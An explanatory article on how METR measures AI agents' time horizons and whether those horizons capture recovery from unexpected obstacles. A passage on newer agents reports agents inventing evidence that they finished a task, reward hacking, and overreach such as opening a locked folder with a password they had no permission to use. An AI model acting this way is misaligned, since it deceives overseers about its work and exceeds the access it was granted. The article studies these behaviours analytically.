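# Whether task-horizon metrics capture recovery from unexpected obstacles

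## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own, expressed as the time the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for more than thirty models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at two seconds. The strongest models of late 2026 have horizons of about a working week. METR's chart of this rise is among the best-known evidence of the speed of AI progress.

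The systems on the chart are agents. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, edit files, read the results and act again until it submits an answer.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to run into something unexpected, so a longer time horizon might mean that agents have become better at handling surprises. It might also mean only that they make fewer mistakes on long stretches of familiar work. These explanations lead to different expectations of how an unsupervised agent will do when something goes wrong, and weighing them requires some knowledge of how METR measures time horizons.

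### Tasks, and the people who attempt them

METR starts from a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. Kwa and colleagues assembled the first one, TH1.0, from three collections: 97 varied software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours (HCAST), seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each (RE-Bench), and 66 single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less that they wrote to measure older models. At the bottom of the range, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions takes eight hours.

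Each task consists of written instructions, a place to submit the result and a program that scores it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its figures, describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. (Whether such tidy tasks leave room for surprises is a matter of dispute.)

To find out how hard a task is, METR pays people to do it. These baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. According to the emptysqua.re blog review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted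 a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Kwa and colleagues used 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which only 286 succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks.

The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three baseliners finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the human time is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow worker, which suits data where people differ by multiples. Failed attempts are excluded, so a fourth baseliner who gives up after three hours does not change the result.

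Counting only successful human attempts affects the measured horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to include failed human attempts, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. An increase makes sense, because if the tasks were harder than the successful attempts suggest, solving them shows more ability. The rule also hides differences in how often unexpected obstacles defeat people. For example, two tasks might each have a human time of one hour. Every baseliner finishes the first, but the second contains a trap that defeats half of the people who try it, while the rest get past it or never meet it. METR's procedure assigns both tasks the same length, so human time is a poor measure of how likely a task is to defeat people.

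The human times are also less exact than a number in minutes suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the newer suite, TH1.1, typically has about four human attempts per task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks with no usable measurement. Baseliners also start without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long someone who knew the project would need. When Kwa and colleagues checked this on changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

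### From runs to a horizon

Once it has human times for the tasks, METR gives the same tasks to an agent. Its staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, and then run it on a separate, larger test set. Because a model's behavior varies, they run it several times independently on each task, about eight times in the 2025 paper and six on METR's later page. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, the mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

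The result is a list of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. Success generally falls as human time rises, and METR summarises the fall with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task, t is the task's human time, and h and β are fitted to each agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases.

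In an invented example, an agent makes 100 runs at each of seven task lengths, and fitting the curve with base-2 logarithms gives h = 2 hours and β = 0.6.

| Human time of task | Successful runs out of 100 | Probability on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 82 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 67 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 48 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39 | 35% |
| 8 hours | 19 | 23% |
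| 16 hours | 15 | 14% |

For a four-hour task, log₂ 2 − log₂ 4 is −1. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −0.6, and σ(−0.6) is about 0.35, so the curve predicts a success rate of about 35%. The agent's 50% horizon is two hours, even though it succeeded in only 48 of 100 attempts at that length, because the curve is fitted to all seven rows.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The function σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore still fails one in five tasks of that length. The roughly fivefold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

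A 50% success rate at a given task length can mean that an agent succeeds about half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently determines whether the agent succeeds, and the curve does not show what it is.

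Curves other than the logistic also fit the data. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Their version predicted held-out results better. In it, difficulty rises at a nearly constant rate with each doubling over most of the range but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. They do not dispute METR's finding of exponential growth.

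### Difficulty, not running time

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take humans. Many people take it to be the length of time an agent can work alone, an easy mistake given the name, but METR says it does not mean this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports *MIT Technology Review*'s view that readers often misinterpreted the original chart.

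The formula does not include the agent's running time. METR caps the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and the time that a run may use, but within those limits an agent that finishes a two-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes all afternoon. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go. So an agent with a 16-hour horizon may never have worked for 16 hours. Conversely, an agent that watches a server for a week and restarts it when it stops has run for a long time without showing a long horizon.

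METR does not count a series of separate short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This comes close to a definition of coping with surprises, but it describes the typical long task, and the scoring program records only whether the final result passes.

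### Three versions of the suite

A model's time horizon depends on the task suite used to measure it, and METR has changed its suite twice. TH1.0, released in March 2025, had 170 tasks, only 14 of which took people eight hours or more. TH1.1, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and corrected 53 others, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to reward-hack. This brought the total to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but this reflects the width of those margins as much as the stability of the estimates.

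TH1.1 soon became too easy, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, already calls it "nearly saturated". Saturation makes the estimate less reliable because the curve needs both successes and failures to locate the 50% point. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move it a long way. The long tasks also had the weakest human times, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

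In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She writes that she does not take the number literally, because the task suite has many fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and the human times for the very long tasks are more often guesses. Both problems are more serious for horizons above 16 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable on that suite.

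METR responded with a third task suite, TH2, introduced on November 20, 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones and that some are more open-ended. The newest published horizons on TH2 are about one human working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology outlet The Information, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level. A 40-hour horizon from TH2 and a 12-hour horizon from TH1.1 come from different tasks, so readers should be careful about taking the ratio between them.

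### Obstacles, recovery and routine

None of these steps records whether an agent met an unexpected obstacle, meaning something that blocks its plan and that it did not foresee. These obstacles come from different sources. Suppose, for example, that an agent has to write a program that fetches each day's orders from an online shop's service and stores them in a database.

An obstacle may be the agent's own mistake. For example, the agent might delete a line that a program needs while tidying a configuration file, so the program no longer starts. Because the cause is among its recent actions, the agent can review its changes and undo the one that caused the problem.

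The obstacle may instead be a hidden difficulty, present in the task from the beginning. According to the service's documentation, prices are in euros, but the service sends them in cents, so every total comes out a hundred times too large. Rechecking its own steps will not help the agent, because it followed the documentation correctly. It has to doubt the documentation, which it had good reason to trust. A human baseliner would have faced the same problem.

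An obstacle may also be an outside change that happens during the task. For example, the company that runs a service may switch off the old login method halfway through, so requests that worked an hour earlier start to fail. The agent must then return to a part of its program that it had tested and that was correct at the time.

An agent recovers from an obstacle when it notices the obstacle, changes its approach and still finishes the task. An agent that sends the same rejected request twenty times has noticed a problem but has not changed its approach. One that stops and reports that the login no longer works has not finished the task, although in some settings its employer might prefer that to an improvised workaround. An agent that avoids a mistake in the first place has been careful, but it has not recovered from anything.

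Routine chaining, by contrast, means completing a long sequence of familiar steps, none of which calls for a new approach. Moving a large program to a new version of a library can be like this. If three hundred files have to be changed in a particular order, the work does not split into independent pieces, so it counts as one long task under METR's rule. But each change follows the same pattern, and the difficulty is in making all of them without a mistake.

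Making fewer mistakes and repairing more of them can lengthen an agent's horizon by the same amount, so the two are hard to tell apart from outside. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in 100 and never repairs any gets through 69 steps about half the time, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If it made a mistake on only one step in 200, it would get through 138 steps half the time, which doubles its horizon. An agent that still makes a mistake on one step in 100 but repairs half of them also leaves an unrepaired mistake on one step in 200, so its horizon is 138 steps too.

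If the horizon measures recovery, an agent with a longer horizon should cope better with an obstacle even in a short task. If an agent with a one-hour horizon and an agent with a ten-hour horizon both attempt the same 30-minute job, once with correct documentation and once with the error about cents, the ten-hour agent should lose a much smaller share of its successes to the error. Its logs should also show it changing course after setbacks, and it should keep its lead on untidy work.

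If longer horizons come mainly from chaining routine steps, the ten-hour agent should still do better on the clean version, but the bad documentation should reduce both agents' performance by about the same proportion. Horizons measured on tasks full of obstacles should then be much shorter than the published ones, and might grow more slowly.

On one view, the curve alone cannot show whether a time horizon captures recovery from unexpected obstacles, because the same curve is compatible with either answer. Useful evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as logs of what agents did when they got stuck or experiments that deliberately introduce obstacles. The answer could also depend on the kind of obstacle. An agent can make and repair its own mistakes in any task long enough to contain them, but it meets an outside change only if someone built one into the task or one happens by chance.

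## The view that long tasks cannot be finished without recovery

One answer is that a long time horizon already implies an ability to recover, because METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent unit of work that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". Searching ten million words of text for a few phrases doesn't qualify, and neither do the thousand mathematics problems. Debugging does, because each repair exposes the next problem.

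Suppose the program for the online shop is finished but its daily totals are wrong. A programmer finds that prices arrive in cents and divides them by a hundred. The totals are now close enough to the shop's accounts for her to notice that some orders appear twice, which nobody could see while every figure was a hundred times too large. She deletes entries that share an order number, but this also removes the refunds, because each refund has the same number as the order it cancels. Three people could not have divided these repairs among themselves at the start, since only the first problem was visible then.

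Cotra makes a similar point about ordinary one-hour tasks. If one person wrote a print statement, another read the error message and a third changed the code, debugging a single failing test would go badly, because the right next action depends on everything that came before it.

An agent that could not change its approach would get no further than the first repair. If an agent completes half of such tasks, then, it must be able to recover, and a horizon that grows from minutes to days must include better recovery. How much recovery this requires depends on how often runs meet an obstacle. Call that share of runs o, the share of those runs in which the agent recovers r, and the overall success rate s. Even if the agent succeeds every time nothing blocks it,

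s ≤ (1 − o) + o·r, and therefore r ≥ (s + o − 1) / o

If an agent meets an obstacle in nine runs out of ten and succeeds in half of all runs, it must have recovered in at least 44% (0.4 / 0.9) of the runs with an obstacle. If it meets one in only four runs out of ten, it could succeed in half of all runs without ever recovering.

The meaning of a rising success rate depends on the source of the obstacle. Every agent that attempts a task meets its hidden difficulties, such as the prices in cents, so an agent that starts to succeed there has either become better at recovering or learned enough about such services to expect the problem. But an agent can also raise s just by making fewer mistakes of its own, which lowers o and leaves r unchanged. The argument from long tasks is therefore much stronger for hidden difficulties than for an agent's own mistakes.

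METR's rule also excludes less than the argument needs, because it allows routine chained work, such as moving three hundred files to a new version of a library. METR's explanation of why length matters fits routine work as well as debugging. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR post that announced the measure, observes that agents seem to "struggle with stringing together longer sequences of actions" more than they lack the skills for single steps. An agent could struggle in this way because it cannot get past setbacks, or because it makes one mistake too many in familiar work.

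The rule may also separate tasks less well at the lengths horizons have now reached. Cotra thinks an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is hard to share out because its parts keep affecting each other. She thinks a month-long project splits fairly well, and she suspects that most larger software projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. The strongest agents have horizons of about 40 hours, which is between these two lengths.

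### What people spend the time on

Screen recordings of people working on METR's tasks offer some evidence of how common obstacles are. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of METR's baseliners to see how they spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25 to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of passing network traffic from one machine to another).

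Little of this is recovery. Looking up a forgotten command may be a small obstacle for a person, but it is seldom one for an agent. When METR had models and human baseliners attempt changes to its own software, the people asked questions such as what DVC, a data-tracking tool, was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. If the quarter holds for long tasks too, less than three quarters of the human time is left for writing code, waiting for programs to run and dealing with obstacles. Kwa and colleagues do not break down that remainder, so the recordings give only a loose upper limit on the time people spend stuck.

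One of those changes to METR's software shows that a task can take a human a long time without any obvious obstacle. The task was to add simple comments to ten Python files. Someone who maintained the code needed less than five minutes, while a baseliner took 93. The baseliner probably spent the extra time learning unfamiliar code. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed in all of about 30 attempts.

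Some long tasks are long because they need specialist knowledge. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein describes a task built on an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. The agent has to find two inputs that produce the same code. Rein thinks the task demands expertise more than a long sequence of actions, because the main difficulty is knowing which published attacks apply and how to adapt them. An agent that knows the MD5 literature well may finish it without meeting an unexpected obstacle. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post by a contributor to METR's original paper, suggests that the rule against splittable tasks may have filled the suite with problems like this.

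Two other observations better support the view that long tasks demand recovery. Baseliners often succeed in fewer than half their attempts at the longer tasks, which would be odd if the work were all routine. However, Kwa and colleagues attribute a substantial part of these failures to missing expertise, boredom and a payment scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early and move on to an easier task. Rein also says that, as of September 2025, agents took only about 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a great deal of reasoning before each one. An agent that finishes a day's human work in 30 actions is not carrying out hundreds of familiar steps one at a time, although a single action can be a long script that does much of the routine work.

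### Why GPT-4 and o1 failed

If long tasks cannot be finished without recovery, agents with longer horizons should handle setbacks better. Researchers can test this by reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. They assigned each failure a single cause.

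| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment of the task | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Poor planning means that the plan could not have worked or that the tools did not suit it. The reasoning category covers errors at a crucial step. An agent abandons a task prematurely when it stops partway and submits nonsense or an answer it has not checked. Repeating failed actions means repeating an unproductive action, such as running a command that keeps returning an error, without trying another approach.

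Repetition caused 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. Kwa and colleagues take this as evidence that models have become better at adapting to mistakes, which they list among the main causes of longer horizons, along with reliability, logical reasoning and tool use.

They also picked five groups of tasks on which newer models did much better than older ones: training machine-learning models, taking apart compiled programs, solving security puzzles, allowing for the agent's own limitations, and defeating an opponent's strategy. Contractors then read every run on these tasks. They found that early models usually failed to correct even trivial mistakes, and that recovery improved from GPT-4o onwards.

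Two runs of a small Python debugging task illustrate the change. GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a file, tried many times to repair the error, never understood it and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the newer of two versions) began just as badly. It added code in the wrong place, then tried several times to patch the right file with a command-line editing tool, which left indentation errors and duplicate functions. Finally it rewrote the whole file from scratch, which worked. This is recovery in the full sense, because the agent noticed that its method was failing and replaced it.

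The samples are small, but chance is a poor explanation for the fall in repetition. If repetition caused the same share of both models' failures, a difference as wide as 12 and 2 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. This estimate comes from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. The rise in abandonment from 8 to 16 is less certain, because under the same assumption a difference that wide would occur about 7% of the time.

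Abandonment is a bigger problem for the claim that recovery improved. An agent that meets a difficulty and submits an unchecked answer has failed to recover, as has one that runs the same command twenty times. Together, repetition and abandonment account for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures (65%) and 18 of o1's 32 (56%). By this count, o1 mostly replaced one kind of failed recovery with another. The count is probably too harsh, because many of the abandoned runs ended before the agent had looked at all the code or information it needed, so the agent was careless but may never have met an obstacle.

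The failures also came from different tasks. Because o1 solved more of the suite, the tasks it still failed were harder, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this as one reason it abandoned more of them. This also makes the fall in repetition more impressive, because harder tasks should give a model more chances to get stuck. And because o1 failed less often overall, its rate of looping per attempt fell even more than the table shows.

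GPT-4 and o1 also ran in different scaffolds. GPT-4 used Modular, where the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and the model sees the result. METR used Triframe for o1 because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with responding to feedback. At each turn, the model drafts a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six. The scaffold then runs the command with the best score. METR included the commands that ignore the plan to diversify the agent's ideas, which is what a looping agent needs. Triframe may therefore account for some of the fall from 12 to 2.

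Someone who thinks horizons capture recovery can accept this, because a time horizon describes the whole agent, whether the model or the scaffold supplies the fresh idea. The scaffold also seems to matter less with better models. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents, built from 14 models and eight scaffolds, on the same 500 software problems, and found that differences between scaffolds shrink as models improve.

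Another reply is that quitting early counts as failing the task, so an agent that keeps abandoning long tasks cannot reach a very long horizon. This is correct, and poor recovery can therefore hold a horizon back, but it does not show how much of the growth in horizons came from better recovery and how much from fewer slips.

The transcript examples also mostly show one kind of obstacle. The misplaced backslash and the botched patches were mistakes the agents themselves had made a few steps earlier, and error messages pointed to them. Neither involved an outside change during the work. The skill of noticing a failure, finding its cause and revising the plan may well carry over to other obstacles, but testing this requires experiments with planted obstacles.

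### Transcripts of newer agents

The horizon of o1 was only about 39 minutes, so the comparison with GPT-4 covers an early part of the growth. Several later studies examine newer transcripts, mostly from agents that write and repair software.

The best evidence that recovery matters comes from *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through the command line. Successful and failed runs received visible signs of an error at similar rates. But before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The study concludes that an agent's success depends less on avoiding errors than on recovering from them. Failed runs may have involved harder errors, so part of the gap could reflect the tasks. The study also compares successful runs with failed ones, not agents with different horizons.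 An agent with a ten-hour horizon might make fewer errors than one with a one-hour horizon but recover from them no more often.

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the errors of eight models on the company's own coding benchmark. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) studied three agents on problems from real software projects. It found that success depended partly on abandoning unproductive searches, and that longer, more variable runs were often a sign of failure, so an agent that works for a long time after a setback may be stuck.

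Newer agents still fail to recover in the ways METR saw in 2025. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 failed runs by lightweight coding agents into five types. In one type, the agent stalls, repeats ineffective actions or uses up its budget. In another, a fault in the environment or in the exchange with the model ends the run. The first type is broader than METR's category of repeated actions, because an agent can also run out of budget while making progress.

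Some agents do not recover even with help. *Wink* (2026) tested a system that watches a coding agent, detects misbehavior such as a command with the wrong arguments, and tells the agent how to correct course. When the agent still did not recover, the most common reason was that it ignored the instruction (37%). In 22% of these cases it ended the task too early, and in 19% a tool or the programming environment failed. The rest were split equally between conflicting edits that were hard to merge and agents that misjudged their own state. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* also reports that models often persist with a failing approach instead of switching to another.

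Other failures look like successes. *Failure as a Process* found that in 26% of failed runs the agent invented evidence that it had finished. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to complete the work or appear to. METR's reviewers rescore runs in which they catch cheating, so those runs should not count as successes in a horizon. Overreach is harder to classify. An agent that finds a folder locked, opens it with a password it had no permission to use and finishes the job has noticed an obstacle, changed its approach and completed the task. This meets the definition of recovery, though few employers would want an agent to do it.

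## The view that the tasks are too orderly to test recovery

In most of the recoveries in METR's 2025 transcripts, an agent fixes its own mistake after an error message points to it. Critics of the time horizon think METR's tasks give agents little else to recover from. If they are right, an agent can reach a long horizon and still cope badly with a vague request, a wrong document or a service that changes halfway through the job.

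Much of the evidence for this view comes from METR itself. On its page of current measurements, METR calls the tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work, and Kwa and colleagues list five features that distinguish them from that work. Each removes some obstacles but not others.

### What the tasks leave out

The environments typically change little unless the agent changes them. In the online-shop task, for example, nobody would switch off the old login method while the agent was working, so the agent could safely treat any part of its program that had passed a test as finished.

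The tasks also involve no other autonomous agents, so they leave out changes made by others, such as a colleague editing the same file or a competitor responding to a move. Five tasks come close to including another agent by asking for code that holds up against an adversary.

Automatic scoring mainly removes hidden difficulties in the request itself. A program in the task environment decides the score, so the instructions have to specify what counts as an answer. Kwa and colleagues think this tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. Suppose the shop's owner asks for daily sales and means sales after refunds. A contractor would have to notice the ambiguity and ask. In an automatically scored task, the instructions have to specify which figure is wanted, or capable agents would fail for misunderstanding the request. Automatic scoring doesn't remove difficulties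 hidden in code or data, as in the 56-minute task of inferring conversion rules from example files.

Few of the tasks make an agent ration a resource, though a limit can turn a small mistake into a lasting obstacle. If the shop's service accepted only ten test requests and the agent had wasted eight, it would have to find a way to check its program with the remaining two. Without the limit, it could send another request.

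Very few tasks penalize a single mistake, apart from submitting an answer too early. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. They chose forgiving tasks partly because baseliners would fail more often on unforgiving ones, and METR would have to pay for more attempts. Agents can therefore make mistakes throughout the suite, but these are usually easy to repair. An agent can restore a line it deleted from a configuration file, for example, but it couldn't undo emailing wrong invoices to 4,000 customers.

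Every task is also possible. METR checked this by having a person complete each one at least once. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means an agent never has to work out that a job cannot be done as described, and giving up is never the right answer.

Almost no tasks in the suite involve outside changes, so an agent that could not handle them at all might have the same horizon as one that handled them well. When METR rated its tasks for features like these, agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length predicted, though they improved over time at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

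### Weak feedback and unread documentation

In an orderly task, an agent can usually find out quickly whether its work is correct. Kwa and colleagues observed that without clear feedback or an easy check, such as a script that tests the answer, every model they tested often had difficulty telling whether its solution was right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", ask the agent to guess a hidden function that it can't probe freely. So the suite contains some weak-feedback tasks, and an agent that became better at them would have a slightly longer horizon.

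The cents error in the online-shop example is an obstacle of this kind, because it produces no error message. An agent has to notice a problem before it can recover from it, so an agent that relies on error messages will do well on obstacles that produce them and miss many of the others.

The agents also tended to assume they knew how to do a task, and to reconsider only after failing. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented an API, the interface through which programs use a service. The agents typically guessed the API's addresses and opened the file only after an error. In a security puzzle, they had to open a file in an unknown encoding (the way a file stores its characters). When their first guess failed, even the best models tried one encoding after another. Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the encoding.

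An agent that reads the documentation after an error and then finishes the task has recovered. Its wrong guess wasted only a little time, so the task counts as a full success when the horizon is calculated. Guessing before reading would be harmful with a service that locks an account after five bad requests.

METR made these observations on models from 2025 and earlier. For 2026 models, the evidence on weak feedback is indirect but consistent with them. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's November 2026 update found models still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task gives an agent a quick way to check its work, but both are hard for other reasons too, so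 the lack of feedback may not be the main cause of the poor results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

It is harder to know whether 2026 models still guess before they read. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), a critique of the suite's size, reports a 94% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that take people between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. If Opus 4.6 still guesses first, doing so barely lowers its success rate on tasks of that length, so the score can't show whether it does. Transcripts could, as could tasks in which a wrong guess does lasting damage.

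### Practice on tasks that a program can grade

Tasks that a program can score are also useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. METR's tasks have the right form for this.

Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that benchmarks made of gradable tasks will tend to overestimate real-world performance, because AI companies train their models extensively on tasks with checkable answers. Benchmark makers could avoid this by building more realistic settings than the companies have built for training, but Kwa thinks this is hard.

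*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay critical of the measure, adds that gradable problems may be unusually easy. Their success criteria are known in advance, and progress can often be measured too. The essay argues that such problems tend to lie closer to existing knowledge, with exceptions such as some famous open problems in mathematics. Many real problems are problems because nobody yet knows what a solution would look like. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to these problems. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

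This kind of training could lengthen horizons without improving recovery. An agent that has worked through hundreds of security puzzles will expect odd file encodings and get stuck on them less often. Its horizon gets longer, but it may be no better at handling a difficulty it has never seen.

Training can also teach recovery, though. An agent gets no reward until its work passes the test, so it gets a lot of practice at noticing failures and changing its approach. But it practises only on failures that a test exposes. This would produce agents that respond well to error messages and badly to silent faults, which is roughly the pattern Kwa and colleagues described. They also suggest that this sort of training may explain why horizons seem to have grown faster since 2024, but leave open whether it was a one-time gain.

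METR keeps the content of most of its tasks private so that AI systems do not train on them, by accident or on purpose, and it requires zero data retention for the private tasks. It checks for reward hacking with automatic flags from language models and keyword searches, and with review by several people. These measures make it unlikely that memorised answers or cheating explain the long horizons, but a company can still train on similar tasks, because it needs to know only what type of task METR uses.

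### The fourteen tasks that decided the 2025 horizons

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) argues that companies do know this. The documentation for HCAST, the largest of METR's task collections, describes every task in order of length. During 2025, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and the post counts only 14 tasks of that length in METR's data. Most HCAST tasks of about this length are machine-learning work or capture-the-flag contests, which are security puzzles in which the solver extracts hidden text. AI companies already train their models on both, so a company could lengthen its horizon with more such training, perhaps without intending to. The post does not accuse any company of training for the chart, and says they probably do this training for other reasons.

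Its main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes even though it solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. The estimate was low because the model solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours. There were only six such tasks, and most were capture-the-flag contests. The post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cyberattack skills because they are dangerous. If so, a training decision about one subject lowered an estimate that many people read as a general measure of long-task ability.

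A rough calculation shows how sensitive the horizon was to one or two extra successes. The 14 tasks between one and four hours span two doublings, or seven tasks per doubling. If each extra success moves an agent's horizon past the next task in order of length, one success lengthens the horizon by about 10% and two by about 22%. A commenter on the post points out that Opus 4.5 solved 75% of the suite and GPT-5 solved 70%, but Opus 4.5 had roughly twice the horizon.

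In 2026, informative tasks were again in short supply, this time at greater lengths. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that Opus 4.6's 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information, and asks METR for tasks lasting 16 hours to five days.

Other comments on the 2025 post defend the trend. A METR employee fitted a different curve to the data and still found exponential growth, and another commenter found a similar trend without assuming a particular curve. A third replied that the case rests on six years of earlier data and similar trends on other benchmarks, as well as the 14 tasks.

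SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects such as Django. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons grew exponentially on it too, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. METR (2026) enlarged that suite to TH1.1 and found the doubling time unchanged at 196 days, though the comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human times, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

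These replies largely answer the worry that the growth is a statistical accident. They do much less to answer the worry that the tasks are too orderly, because SWE-bench Verified includes only well-specified problems whose solutions a program can check. Benchmarks that all leave out outside changes can show very similar trends without testing whether agents can handle such changes.

### Whether human time measures one kind of difficulty

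A more basic objection is that the time a task takes people may not measure a single kind of difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares the roughly five years Claude Shannon took to discover information theory with the roughly three Roald Amundsen took to sail the Northwest Passage, and questions whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be hard in ways that don't fit on one scale. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel is physically hard, for example, while persuading a head of state to end a war is hard for other reasons.

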